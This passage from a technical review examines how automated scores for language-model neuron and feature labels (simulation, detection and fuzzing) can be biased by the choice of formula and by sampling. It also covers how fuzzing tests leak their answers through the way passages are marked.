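More random excerpts would help, but it would take about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing "2001" at least once, and the simulator would have to predict an activation for every token in them. Generating text that fits the label, as Huang and colleagues did, takes much less computation.

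The opposite error, a label that leaves out part of what the neuron does, can go undetected for a similar reason. If a neuron fires at full strength on years and more weakly on website names, its top excerpts will be about years. Selecting excerpts this way keeps website names out of the explainer's input and probably out of the test too.

### What the audit takes for granted

The audit's first assumption is that any activation above zero counts as firing. This is a much stricter test than OpenAI's claim about top activations required. For example, a neuron might fire at 10 on five tokens that fit its label and at 1 on twenty tokens that don't. On ten excerpts of 64 tokens, a simulator that predicts only the five strong activations would score 0.98. But the same label has a recall of only 0.2 if every activation above zero counts equally, because it misses the twenty weak ones.

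A defender of the simulation score can therefore discount some of the low recall. The low precision is harder to dismiss because the zero threshold favours the label here. Even a very weak activation on "herself" would have counted as a success, so a higher threshold could only have lowered precision. The "2001" argument also explains the low precision, but not the low recall.

The other assumption is that a label picks out a definite set of words, and that GPT-3.5 can identify them. Huang and colleagues discuss this problem at some length. Over 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". One is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover pizza toppings or all Italian food. Another common form names a general concept and then a special case, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether question marks count. If GPT-3.5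 interprets such a label too broadly, it will suggest words on which the neuron doesn't fire, which lowers precision, while too narrow an interpretation lowers recall. GPT-4 may also have interpreted the same label differently when it simulated the neuron. Some of the audit's errors may therefore arise because the two models interpreted a vague phrase differently, though a person reading the label would face the same uncertainty.

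The test sentences were also artificial. GPT-3.5 wrote short sentences around isolated words, and a neuron that depends on context may behave differently in the longer passages that GPT-4 used to write the label. For example, the weekday neuron's response to a day depended on the word before it. This neuron's failure on the test counts against its label even if the sentences lacked the right context, because the label doesn't mention any context.

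### From neurons to features

Researchers who trained sparse autoencoders soon took over the score. In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), applied it to features from Pythia-70M, a small language model. They printed the labels of the first five features in one of their dictionaries, whose order is arbitrary:

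| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| parts of individual names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| instances of the letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| the number "5", with low to moderate activation on personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" bases the claim in its title largely on a comparison of average scores. Using 150 features per method, Cunningham and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features scored higher than individual neurons, random directions and the output of two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared in the last one. They suggest that later features may be more complex, or easier to describe by their effect on the output, which the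 explainer never sees. The comparison is better supported than any single label because every method was tested in the same way. However, like the original score, it will rarely reveal that a method's labels are too broad, because it uses only ten excerpts per feature.

The approach spread quickly. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that Anthropic's researchers used similar techniques for their features in 2023 and 2024. Bricken and colleagues were cautious about relying on any one number because they had looked for a single measure of whether an autoencoder was working and found none satisfactory. The automatic score also failed their test with scrambled weights, which supported this caution.

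By 2024 some groups were looking for replacements for simulation scoring. EleutherAI objected that simulation is too lenient towards broad labels. Its example was a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given only the label "stop" could mark the word everywhere and still get a high correlation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced simpler tests, in which the scorer answers yes or no about a passage or its marked tokens instead of predicting a number for each token.

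Another remedy is to keep the correlation but calculate it over far more data. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) does this for neurons in image-recognition networks, using a full test set of 10,000 pictures. A concept that appears in one picture in 1,000 would turn up about ten times. This is practical because an image model only has to estimate how likely each picture is to contain the concept.

The simulation score is still in use in 2026, though usually alongside others. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* calls the procedure the dominant framework for automated interpretability. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested four scores, including this one, for consistency on features from two language models, with Google's Gemini Flash as the simulator. They measured what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. When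 they only reworded the labels, this share was 0.86 for one model and 0.93 for the other, so the simulator was responding to a label's meaning, not its exact wording. When they drew a new random set of activating examples, the share was about zero for both models, and the ten highest-scoring features on one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten highest-scoring on another.

That result came from autoencoder features and a different simulator, so it may not fully apply to the GPT-2 neurons. If it applies even partly, any list of top-scoring labels is less reliable. When researchers pick the best 1,000 of 307,200 scores, each based on ten excerpts, some labels will make the list because the excerpts drawn happened to favor them.

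Chen offers some evidence in the score's favour. He rescored 400 of the GPT-2 neurons using GPT-4's original labels and Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. The average score was 0.197, and it dropped to 0.017 when he shuffled the labels among the neurons, so the simulator was clearly using the labels. Yet a rule that ignores the labels and predicts activity in the top five excerpts, which come first on OpenAI's list, averaged 0.227.

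## How the choice of formula favours labels that are too broad or too narrow

The 300 labels that Huang and colleagues audited had all scored at least 0.8 in simulation, but their mean F1 was 0.56. The two scores were computed on different text, with different scoring models and different formulas. A formula can penalise one kind of wrong label more than another, and in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 formulas for this bias.

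### Two lists of numbers

The NeuronEval framework treats a score as a comparison between two lists of numbers. The researcher runs the target model on a collection of inputs. The first list, a, gives the unit's activation on each input. The second list, c, gives a number from 0 to 1 for how well the label fits each input. A formula s computes the score, s(a, c), from these two lists alone.

Human ratings fit this scheme. Here cᵢ is the share of raters who say that the label fits input i. The researcher sets the highest activations to 1 and all others to 0, rounds c in the same way, and computes

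Σ aᵢcᵢ / Σ aᵢ

which is recall. Every rating of an input outside the top group is multiplied by zero, so there is no reason to collect it, and this is why the method is cheap.

Intersection over union uses the same two lists with a different denominator:

Σ aᵢcᵢ / (Σ aᵢ + Σ cᵢ − Σ aᵢcᵢ)

Network Dissection, an early method for labelling neurons in image-recognition networks, used this formula with a dataset in which people had marked which concept each pixel showed. OpenAI's simulation score uses Pearson correlation as the formula, and c is the list of activations that GPT-4 predicts, one for each token.

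Oikarinen and colleagues fitted the scores from 19 studies into this framework. It doesn't cover scores that compare a label with a "correct" label written by a person. The researchers consider such scores unreliable because many units have no single correct description.

### Deleting half the labels, then doubling them

When a score is computed from two lists, a and c, a researcher can keep list a fixed, deliberately damage list c, and see whether the score drops. Both tests start from a label known to be right, or at least the best available.

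In the missing-labels test, each input on the list of those that fit the label has a 50% chance of being removed, which makes the label too narrow. The extra-labels test makes the label too broad by adding randomly chosen inputs until the list is about twice as long. Oikarinen and colleagues counted a drop in score only if it was larger than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula passed if its score dropped for more than 90% of units, both on average across eight groups of real units and in simulations of ideal units that fire exactly when their label fits.

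The real units came from image networks and two sizes of GPT-2. The GPT-2 units were output neurons, each of which predicts one particular token, so the right label was known. The table shows how often the score dropped under each of the main formulas.

| Formula | Half the positives deleted | Positives doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
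| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Correlation, uniform sampling | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the label and the unit agree. Balanced accuracy calculates that share separately for inputs where the unit fires and inputs where it is silent, then averages the two. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve produced by varying the cut-off for c. Cosine similarity is correlation without first subtracting the averages.

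Only five formulas passed the tests for labels that are too broad or too narrow: F1, IoU, AUPRC, cosine similarity, and correlation with uniform sampling. Recall is the share of firing inputs that the label covers, so it can't drop when the label gets broader. Precision doesn't reliably penalise labels that are too narrow, because randomly removing inputs from those the label covers leaves the share that fire unchanged on average. Its 45.7% result is therefore roughly what chance would give.

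The bottom row matters most for language models because it describes the kind of sampling OpenAI used. Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 inputs from the most active 0.2% and 25 at random. On average, the score dropped for 60.3% of units when the label was made twice as broad. It dropped for 93% and 94% of units in the two models tested on bird photographs, but for only 45% to 51% in the other six groups, which is no better than chance. Each bird concept appears in at least 5% of the pictures, whereas a typical class in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, appears in 0.1%.

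On the two GPT-2 models, top-and-random correlation also did badly when positives were deleted, as its score fell for only 69% and 75% of neurons. In language models, this kind of sampling therefore often fails to detect both labels that are too broad and labels that are too narrow, so it does not simply favour broad ones.

Anthropic's two large studies, by Bricken and colleagues and by Templeton and colleagues, scored explanations automatically. Oikarinen and colleagues class these scores as a variant that correlates ranks instead of values on a top-and-random sample. This variant failed both tests, with drops of 80% and 60%.

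Errors in real labels may not be random. A neuron that detects one breed of dog is more likely to be labelled "dog" than "that breed and some teapots". So Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test on an ImageNet model, replacing each class with the next broader category in WordNet, a database of word meanings. The same formulas passed and the same ones failed, though some of the failing ones did better than before. For example, top-and-random correlation dropped for 70% of neurons, compared with 47% in the earlier test.

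The pass marks are also averages, so they can hide weaker results in some groups. On the output neurons of one network trained to recognise places, deleting half the positives lowered F1 and IoU for only 57% of neurons. Correlation with uniform sampling scored at least 97% on both tests in every group.

### A feature that fires on ten texts

Most of the failures occur because the unit fires on very few inputs. If a feature fires on 10 of 10,000 texts, and its label fits those 10 and 10 others, then the feature doesn't fire on half of the texts the label fits. The same is true of a feature that fires on 4,000 of the texts and has a label that fits those 4,000 and 4,000 others.

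| Formula | Feature fires on 10 texts | Feature fires on 4,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 0.999 | 0.60 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.67 |
| Precision | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.41 |

For the rare feature, label and feature agree on 9,990 texts, but on 9,980 of those the feature doesn't fire and the label doesn't apply. A label that fitted no text would have the same accuracy of 0.999, since it would be wrong only on the 10 texts where the feature fires. Balanced accuracy is meant to correct for this, but it doesn't help here. The label is right on all 10 texts where the feature fires and on 9,980 of the 9,990 where it doesn't, so its balanced accuracy, the average of those two shares, is 0.9995.

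Oikarinen and colleagues derived how much these scores drop when a perfect label is broadened to cover twice as many inputs. If the unit fires on a fraction γ of inputs, accuracy drops by γ and balanced accuracy by γ / (2(1 − γ)), so both drops approach zero as the unit becomes rarer. Precision and IoU drop by a half and F1 by a third, regardless of γ.

SAE features fire rarely. In the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, the average feature fires on less than one token in 100,000.

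Top-and-random sampling causes the problem again even with a good formula. The label "year 2000 and 2001" in OpenAI's test is an example. If the sample consists of the 10 texts on which the rare feature fires and 10 random ones, the correlation is a perfect 1 about 99% of the time.

F1 can also favour labels for features that fire often, a weakness that neither test is designed to find. A feature that fires on half of all texts and has the useless label "text" gets a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. The rare feature above has the same F1, although its label narrows 10,000 texts down to 20. F1 can rank labels for one feature, but comparing F1 between features that fire at very different rates is risky.

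### Neurons with a known function

A formula that reacts to damage may still fail to pick the right label from a list. In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues tested this on units whose function is known, mostly output neurons of classifiers and of GPT-2. They scored every unit against every candidate label and measured how well the scores ranked correct pairs above incorrect ones. This measure, which they call meta-AUPRC, is 1 if every correct pair outscores every incorrect one and close to 0 for random scores.

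| Formula | Average meta-AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Correlation, uniform sampling | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 |
| Precision | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 0.66 |

The ranking broadly agrees with the two tests, but precision scores almost as high as F1 despite failing one of them. These averages depend heavily on which wrong labels are among the candidates. When the 1,000 ImageNet classes were the candidate labels for an image network's 1,000 output neurons, recall and top-and-random correlation both scored above 0.99. Oikarinen and colleagues then added 400 broader categories, along with a unit for each. Recall fell to 0.08 and top-and-random correlation to 0.44, while ordinary correlation stayed at 0.94.

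Recall works well as long as no broader label is available. It scored 0.995 on GPT-2 XL, where the candidates were single tokens and none included another. But a language model that writes labels freely can always choose a broader one, so the result with the added categories is more relevant to automatic labelling.

This experiment also shows why passing the two tests is necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity passed both and came second here, but its meta-AUPRC fell from 0.90 to 0.04 when Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in one of the bird models. The added constant is irrelevant, because the next layer of a network can absorb it. Correlation subtracts the average first, so its result didn't change, which is why they recommend it over cosine similarity. They also warn that output neurons may differ from hidden ones, whose correct labels nobody knows.

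### Test inputs made from the label

Some scores generate rare examples instead of searching for them. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) does this for image networks. A text-to-image model produces pictures of whatever the label names, and the target network processes them together with a control set of ordinary photographs. One of the paper's two formulas measures how often a generated picture activates the neuron more than a control picture does, across all possible pairs. The other takes the difference between the two sets' average activations and divides it by the spread of the control activations.

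Scores that test a label on images generated from it favour narrow labels. Suppose a neuron responds to pets but gets the label "dog". The generator produces dogs, which all activate the neuron, while most control photographs don't, so the label scores close to the maximum. The score doesn't reflect that the neuron also responds to cats, because the generator produces none. The label "animal" would score lower because the generator would also produce bears and flamingos, which don't activate the neuron.

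A better formula wouldn't fix this by itself, because the list c is faulty. Some of the control photographs probably contain dogs too, but nobody has checked, so the list has a 0 for them. F1 would penalise a correct label for those unmarked dogs. Researchers therefore choose formulas whose scores hardly change when some 1s are missing from the list, which Oikarinen and colleagues think is sensible for this kind of data. But those formulas also hardly lower the score of a label that misses half of what the neuron does. When they deleted half the positives, the average-difference score dropped for only 60% of units, and the pair-counting score for 53%.

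Kopf and colleagues ran a control with random labels. For the output neurons of one network, the correct labels won 98% of the pairs on average and random labels 47%, so the score clearly depends on the label's content. But it is much easier to distinguish a correct label from a random one than from one that is half right.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the same asymmetry for features of language models. Scores based on generated text are high for labels that are ideal or slightly too narrow, and scores based on matching real examples are high for labels that are ideal or slightly too broad. The paper reports both kinds of score, as does *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which gives an example of why one isn't enough. A feature that fires on the expression "under someone's belt" was labelled "belt". The label scored well on natural text, but sentences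 generated from it failed to activate the feature.

This is also the best argument for generated inputs, since they provide the half of the evidence that human ratings of top examples lack. Huang and colleagues used them this way in their audit, but only to measure precision. F1 combines precision with recall. Oikarinen and colleagues tried averaging other pairs of formulas in the same way, and found that combining a formula that passes the first test with one that passes the second usually produces a formula that passes both.

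### Several meanings, or one meaning in context

Oikarinen and colleagues argue that most real failures of labels are forms of the two errors in their tests. A label is too narrow if it names only one of several unrelated things that a neuron fires on. Other units depend on context, so the label "bird" is too broad for a unit that fires only on flying birds.

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) describes a feature in a small language model that had perfect scores on two automatic tests. The feature fired on words such as "search", "looking" and "quest", but it stayed silent on other instances of these words in the same passages, both before and after the ones that activated it. The tests had used random passages as negative examples, and similar passages might have exposed the problem.

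Labels that are too narrow can also score well in simulation, as data from Puri and colleagues suggest, although they write that simulation tends to favour broad explanations. In their sample of 1,000 neurons from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the 10% with the highest simulation scores were only marginally better than the whole sample on two of their measures. They were worse on purity, which is low when a neuron fires strongly on text that doesn't fit its label. Puri and colleagues suggest this is because the explainer had been trained on labels chosen for their simulation scores.

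Any short label for a neuron with several meanings will be too narrow or too broad. "Songs" is too narrow for a neuron that fires on songs and on tax law, and a label that covers both will cover much else. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) therefore gives each unit several descriptions. The crowdsourcing study by Oikarinen and colleagues offers some evidence that this helps. It tested a labelling method that produces weighted lists of concepts, such as three parts "dog" to two parts "cat". For neurons in ResNet-50, an image network, the method's average correlation was 0.18 when limited to one concept and 0.29 when it used an average of 4.4. However, longer labels are harder to understand, and each extra concept needs checking.

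### What a sound formula costs

Calculating correlation requires a judgement about every input, while recall requires judgements only about the inputs on which the unit fires. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three people rate a full set of test pictures for a single neuron and label would cost about $600. Language models are cheaper than people, but *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) still describes precision as extremely expensive to measure with GPT-4 as the simulator.

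A small random sample is no substitute if the concept is rare. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how many inputs each formula needs. With probability 1 − δ, the measured precision is within

√( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

of the true value, where m is the number of sampled inputs that fit the label. To get within 0.1 with 95% confidence, m has to be about 185. The label of the rare feature above fits 20 texts in 10,000, so a random sample would need more than 90,000 texts. This is a worst-case guarantee, and fewer will often do. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy settled down fastest of the five formulas they compared, for rare and for ordinary concepts. The easiest formula to estimate is therefore one of the least informative.

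Oversampling is a legitimate way to save money if the researcher corrects for it afterwards. If an input was ten times as likely to enter the sample as under uniform sampling, it should count one tenth as much. Top-and-random scores omit this correction. Oikarinen and colleagues applied it in their crowdsourcing study and needed about 30 times fewer ratings than with uniform sampling for the same error. Their final estimates still had an expected error of 12% to 16%. The method works best with a cheap first guess at where the label applies.

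No formula or sampling scheme can detect an error in a label unless some input in the collection reveals it. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears in the data without "Hello", the labels "Tom" and "Tom after Hello" produce the same list c, so every formula gives them the same score. The researchers informally checked the study's own features by having language models turn the labels into search patterns. About half of the features had an F1 of at least 0.995, and the rest had labels that were too broad to varying degrees.

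The two tests also don't measure causal effects, because both lists are recorded before the unit affects the output. A feature could have a correlation of 1 with its label and still have no effect on any later layer. Oikarinen and colleagues think this may be the most important limitation of their framework.

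## Detection and fuzzing scores that can be earned without reading the explanation

EleutherAI wanted to label every feature in dictionaries with millions of entries, but scoring them all by simulation would have cost too much. In July 2024 it published two cheaper tests, detection and fuzzing, which researchers now use to compare sparse autoencoders and explainers. In October 2026, Chen showed that a simple rule that doesn't use the label does better than language models given the label on a large set of stored fuzzing tests.

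### Two yes-or-no tests

In detection, the scorer says which passages contain the feature:

1. The researcher collects passages on which the feature fires, with equal numbers from ten bands of activation strength, and adds random passages on which it is silent.
2. A language model gets the label and five of these passages at a time, in random order and without activations.
3. It answers 1 for each passage that it thinks contains the feature and 0 for the others.
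4. The score is the balanced accuracy of these answers.

A scorer that guesses or always answers yes gets 0.5. For each feature, EleutherAI used 50 passages that activated it and 20 that did not. The paper that followed, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used 100 of each.

In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. EleutherAI's first version used 70 passages, and the feature fired somewhere in each. In 50 of them, the marked tokens were those on which the feature fired, and in the other 20 they were randomly chosen from those on which it didn't. The scorer's instructions include an example about positions in American football, where the correct answer is yes if "tight end" is marked but no if both "defensive" and "to the" are marked, because every marked token has to fit.

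The paper estimated what each method would cost with 100 passages per feature:

| Method | Input tokens per feature | 100,000 features with Llama 70B | 100,000 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

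With the best closed models, outside researchers can use only the token-by-token version, because the cheaper one needs token probabilities.

Yes-or-no answers lose some detail, but the paper argues that the loss is small for SAE features because these features are inactive on almost all text, so most of the variation in their activations is between firing and not firing. The lost detail does sometimes matter. One feature, whose label described web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 in fuzzing but only 0.19 in simulation. The simulator had to work out which parts of an address activate the feature, while the fuzzing scorer saw marks either on links or on text that was clearly not a link.

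Fuzzing and detection scores can also differ for the same explanation. A feature labelled as verbs linking a subject to additional information scored 0.9 in fuzzing but 0.43 in detection. The scorer recognised a marked "is" as fitting the label, but couldn't tell from the label which passages would activate the feature.

There is reasonable evidence that detection and fuzzing scores both depend on the label. Features with randomly assigned labels had a median score of 0.51 on each test, compared with about 0.75 for features with their own labels. Across 81 labels, fuzzing scores had the highest correlation with human ratings (0.69), ahead of simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

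### "Stop" after "don't"

EleutherAI's other complaint about simulation was that it is too lenient towards broad labels, such as "stop" for a feature that fires on the word only after "don't" or "won't". EleutherAI also considered a label that is too narrow, "stop, but only after don't", which has perfect precision but misses every "won't stop". The example goes back to a "don't stop" neuron in GPT-2, which OpenAI credits Leo Gao with discovering.

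Detection includes silent passages, but a random sample of them can easily miss the word that would show the label is too broad, as with "2001" in OpenAI's test. If one silent passage in 500 contains "stop", a random sample of 20 has a 4% chance of including the word, and a sample of 100 has an 18% chance. Even if the sample includes the word, one wrong answer among 100 silent passages lowers the balanced accuracy only from 1 to 0.995.

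Fuzzing in its original form is no better at catching this error. The correct marks surround a "stop" that follows "don't" or "won't", and the wrong ones surround random other words. A scorer given the label "stop" therefore judges every example correctly, unless the random marks fall on a second "stop" in the passage.

EleutherAI acknowledged that its own tests also favour recall, and that random counterexamples are weak evidence of precision. A harder version of detection takes the silent passages from text that activates similar features. The paper cites studies in which a significant share of labels could not be used to tell a feature from its close neighbours. EleutherAI's current software library, delphi, can also choose silent passages that resemble the firing ones in meaning. For the "stop" feature, that should produce more silent passages containing "stop".

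In its 2024 results, EleutherAI found that fuzzing scorers failed badly on the wrongly marked passages, although random marks should be easy to reject. It suspected the task was too hard for the models.

### The ninth token

Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers browse features and their labels, stores the results of many fuzzing tests. Chen examined 1,001 stored runs for 500 random features of a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small. All but one used Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. A typical run has 20 passages on which the feature fires and five on which it doesn't. The non-firing passages are ordinary text with arbitrary tokens marked.

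The way the software cuts and marks these passages can reveal the answer. It cuts each firing passage to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak usually falls on the ninth token, in the centre (91.3% of firing passages). It then marks every token with at least 30% of the peak activation, which nearly always includes the centre.

A silent passage has no activations to mark, so the software chooses positions at random. It resets the random number generator to the same starting value each time, so the marks land on the same positions in each of a feature's silent passages, and almost never on the centre.

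The number of marks is a second cue. The software marks as many tokens in each silent passage as the feature is active on in the average firing passage, rounded up. That average includes weak activations, which the software leaves unmarked in firing passages. Silent passages end up with 3.6 marks on average and firing ones with 1.9. Neuronpedia describes the marks in silent passages as random and in the same proportion as in firing ones, which doesn't match these counts.

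Chen tested two rules based on these cues that don't require reading the explanation. The first is to answer yes whenever the centre token has a mark. The second is to answer yes whenever the number of marks differs from the number used in the silent passages. He also tried them on a few newer Neuronpedia runs for Gemma 2 2B and on items he built with delphi.

| Test items | Rule using one position | Rule using the number of marks | Language-model scorers |
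|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small, 500 features | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B, 12 features | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi, default settings, 50 features | 0.978 | 0.944 | none stored |

The Gemma passages are 127 tokens long and the peak can be anywhere, so the centre rule hardly works, but the number of marks still gives the answer. By default, delphi doesn't centre its passages either, but it always marks the 25th of 32 tokens in a silent passage and rarely marks that token in a firing one. The rule for delphi is therefore to answer yes when the 25th token has no mark. Chen also noticed that ten of delphi's 50 test passages for each feature were also in the explainer's input when it wrote the label.

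The fuzzing results on stored runs depend on marks that Chen had to rebuild, because Neuronpedia keeps the text, the activations and the scorer's answers but not the marks. He worked from the current code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If he used the wrong random seed, his marks in the non-activating passages would be in different places from the originals.

He therefore recalculated the centre rule's score with marks at truly random positions. With 3.6 marks on 17 tokens, a mark lands on the centre about a fifth of the time, and the score drops to 0.880. That is still above 0.838 on average, but the rule wins on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, so its advantage is no longer clear. The rule based on the number of marks doesn't depend on their positions, so its 0.969 is the safer result.

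Detection doesn't have this problem, because the scorer sees passages without marks. SAEBench, a set of benchmark tests for sparse autoencoders, uses detection, so none of Chen's rules about marks apply to it. Chen ran detection on 50 Neuronpedia features, with the commercial model Jev as the scorer. Jev scored 0.803 with the real labels and 0.504 with shuffled ones.

### Five sequences at the top of the list

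Chen's rule for OpenAI's simulation data relies on a different cue, the order of the excerpts. It predicts a 1 for every token in the first five excerpts and a 0 for every other token. The rule scored 0.227, against 0.160 for GPT-4, and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 never saw the excerpts in this order, so it can't have used the rule. Chen also thought of the rule only after looking at the data.

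Such a crude rule can do well because the correlation pools the tokens of all ten excerpts. A simulator can earn it by predicting which excerpts are more active on average, or by predicting which tokens are active within an excerpt. The pooled correlation r is the sum of these two parts:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

The first term covers variation within excerpts, where r_w is the correlation between real and predicted activations after subtracting each excerpt's average. The second term covers variation between excerpts, where r_b is the correlation between the real and predicted averages, with longer excerpts counting for more. η² is the share of the variance in the real activations that comes from differences between excerpt averages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

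Chen's rule gives every token in an excerpt the same value, so η̂ is 1 and the first term is zero. That leaves a score of r_b η, which can't exceed η. On these neurons η averaged 0.288, so a predictor given each excerpt's true average, but no information about individual tokens, would comfortably outscore GPT-4.

An ordinary neuron can produce scores of this size. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on eight of the 64 tokens in each of the top five excerpts, and nowhere else. Predicting a 1 for every token in those five excerpts gives a correlation of 0.26, although the prediction is wrong for 56 of the 64 tokens in each.

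The split also helps compare two simulators. On these neurons, Jev scored 0.037 higher than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that lead came from the between-excerpt part of the score and only 0.010 from the within-excerpt part. When Chen compared ranks instead of values, the lead disappeared. Jev seems better than GPT-4 mainly at judging how active a neuron is on an excerpt overall, which is of limited use for checking a label meant to identify particular tokens.

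### Do the scorers use the cues?

Gemini and Llama would have scored close to 0.98 if they had followed the centre rule. They scored much lower, so they were not answering from the centre token alone.

Chen looked for passages where the centre cue and the correct answer disagree. In the stored runs for another 50 features, he found only 16 for each of three scorers. In eleven of these, the feature fired but the centre token was unmarked, and the scorers correctly accepted nine, nine and ten of them. In the other five, the feature did not fire but the centre token was marked, and all three scorers correctly rejected every one. Each scorer therefore went against the cue in 14 or 15 of the 16 passages. The sample is small, but it shows no sign that the scorers relied on the centre token.

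It is less clear whether the scorers use the number of marks. They did somewhat better on features where the rule based on that number also did better, with rank correlations of about 0.3. They may have used the number, or some features may be easier for both the scorers and the rule.

A scorer that answered from the marks alone would do equally well with any label, but in EleutherAI's paper, scores with random labels were close to 0.5. That result comes from different features and probably from an earlier version of the code, so we can't be sure the same is true of Neuronpedia's runs. Marks might also still influence a scorer that has a suitable label but is unsure about a passage.

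The cues are a more serious problem for anyone who trains a scorer on such data. Chen trained a small network on Neuronpedia's centred passages to predict which tokens a feature fires on. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.526 with the real activations of new features. The same network trained without the features' labels reached 0.438, or 83% of that. On ordinary text, the correlation for the network trained with labels fell to 0.193.

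### Rankings, and text without the position cue

A cue that raises every feature's score by the same amount would leave rankings unchanged. To test this, Chen had Jev simulate 49 features twice, once on Neuronpedia's centred passages and once on ordinary web text. For the web text, he cut 64-token windows with the peak at a random position and added an equal number of random windows. Jev's average score was 0.478 on the centred passages and 0.331 on the web text. A predictor that puts a 1 on the centre token and a 0 everywhere else would have scored 0.72 on the centred passages.

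The two rankings of features were nevertheless similar, with a correlation of 0.732. Jev's scores on the centred passages correlated more strongly with its scores on web text than with the centre predictor's scores (0.512). By the criterion Chen set in advance, this doesn't show that the cue changes the ranking.

The experiment also doesn't show that rankings are safe. The same criterion, applied to artificial rankings, reliably detected a problem only once the cue made up about 70% of the mix. The experiment used simulation scores, so it provides little evidence about how fuzzing ranks features.

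Choosing between several labels for one feature is even harder. Neuronpedia had at least two labels for each of the 49 features. In Chen's split test, the top-scoring label on the centred passages differed from the top-scoring label on the web text 29% of the time, but the top label differed about as often between two halves of the same set of passages. With so few passages per feature, the scores couldn't reliably show which label was better, with or without a cue.

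The best evidence that models do use the labels comes from the web text, where no single position rule for all features scored above 0.015. Jev scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and most of its score came from the part within excerpts. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

Chen also worked out how to remove the cues from fuzzing. If each silent passage gets the marks of a randomly chosen firing passage of the same length for the same feature, no rule based on marks alone can score above 0.5 on average. He hasn't built or scored such a test. His evidence without the position cue therefore supports simulation, and nobody yet knows what the models in Neuronpedia's runs would score in fuzzing without the cues.

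### The author and the commercial scorer

This is a single-author preprint, and Chen plans to release the code when the paper is published. Several of the results depend on Jev, a commercial product made by TypeSafe AI, so any connection between Chen and the company would matter, but the sources cited here show none. He declares no affiliation with TypeSafe and no funding from it. His web page lists him as chief technology officer of Dimension Gate, which develops AI agents, and as a former research scientist at TikTok. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a page about a talk by TypeSafe's chief executive, names three founders, and Chen is not among them.

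Jev is hard to assess from outside because, as Tang and Zheng (2026) note in *Typed Decision Models*, its architecture and training data are not public. They reviewed 28 papers from the first days after its release in September 2026 and found that its clearest advantages were in speed and cost, while accuracy gaps remained on harder tasks. Chen can't rule out that Jev's training data included OpenAI's neuron files, which have been public since 2023. This could affect its score on those neurons, but he computed the activations for the web text himself.

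The fuzzing result doesn't depend on Jev at all. It compares simple rules with answers that Gemini and Llama had already given.

### What a reported fuzzing score can show

A fuzzing score of 0.84 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but below the 0.97 that a scorer can get by counting marks. To interpret it, a reader needs the same scorer's result on the same passages with shuffled labels. If the shuffled-label score is near 0.5, the real label is helping the scorer separate the right kind of token from random ones. The fuzzing score is then useful for weeding out bad labels in a large dictionary, one of the uses EleutherAI had in mind.

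Small score differences between individual features mean very little in Neuronpedia's runs, because with only five silent passages, one wrong answer about any of them changes the score by 0.1. Scores from different sources also aren't directly comparable, because they depend on how the software cuts and marks the text. Van der Ben and colleagues found that such pipeline choices account for most of the variation in automatic scores.

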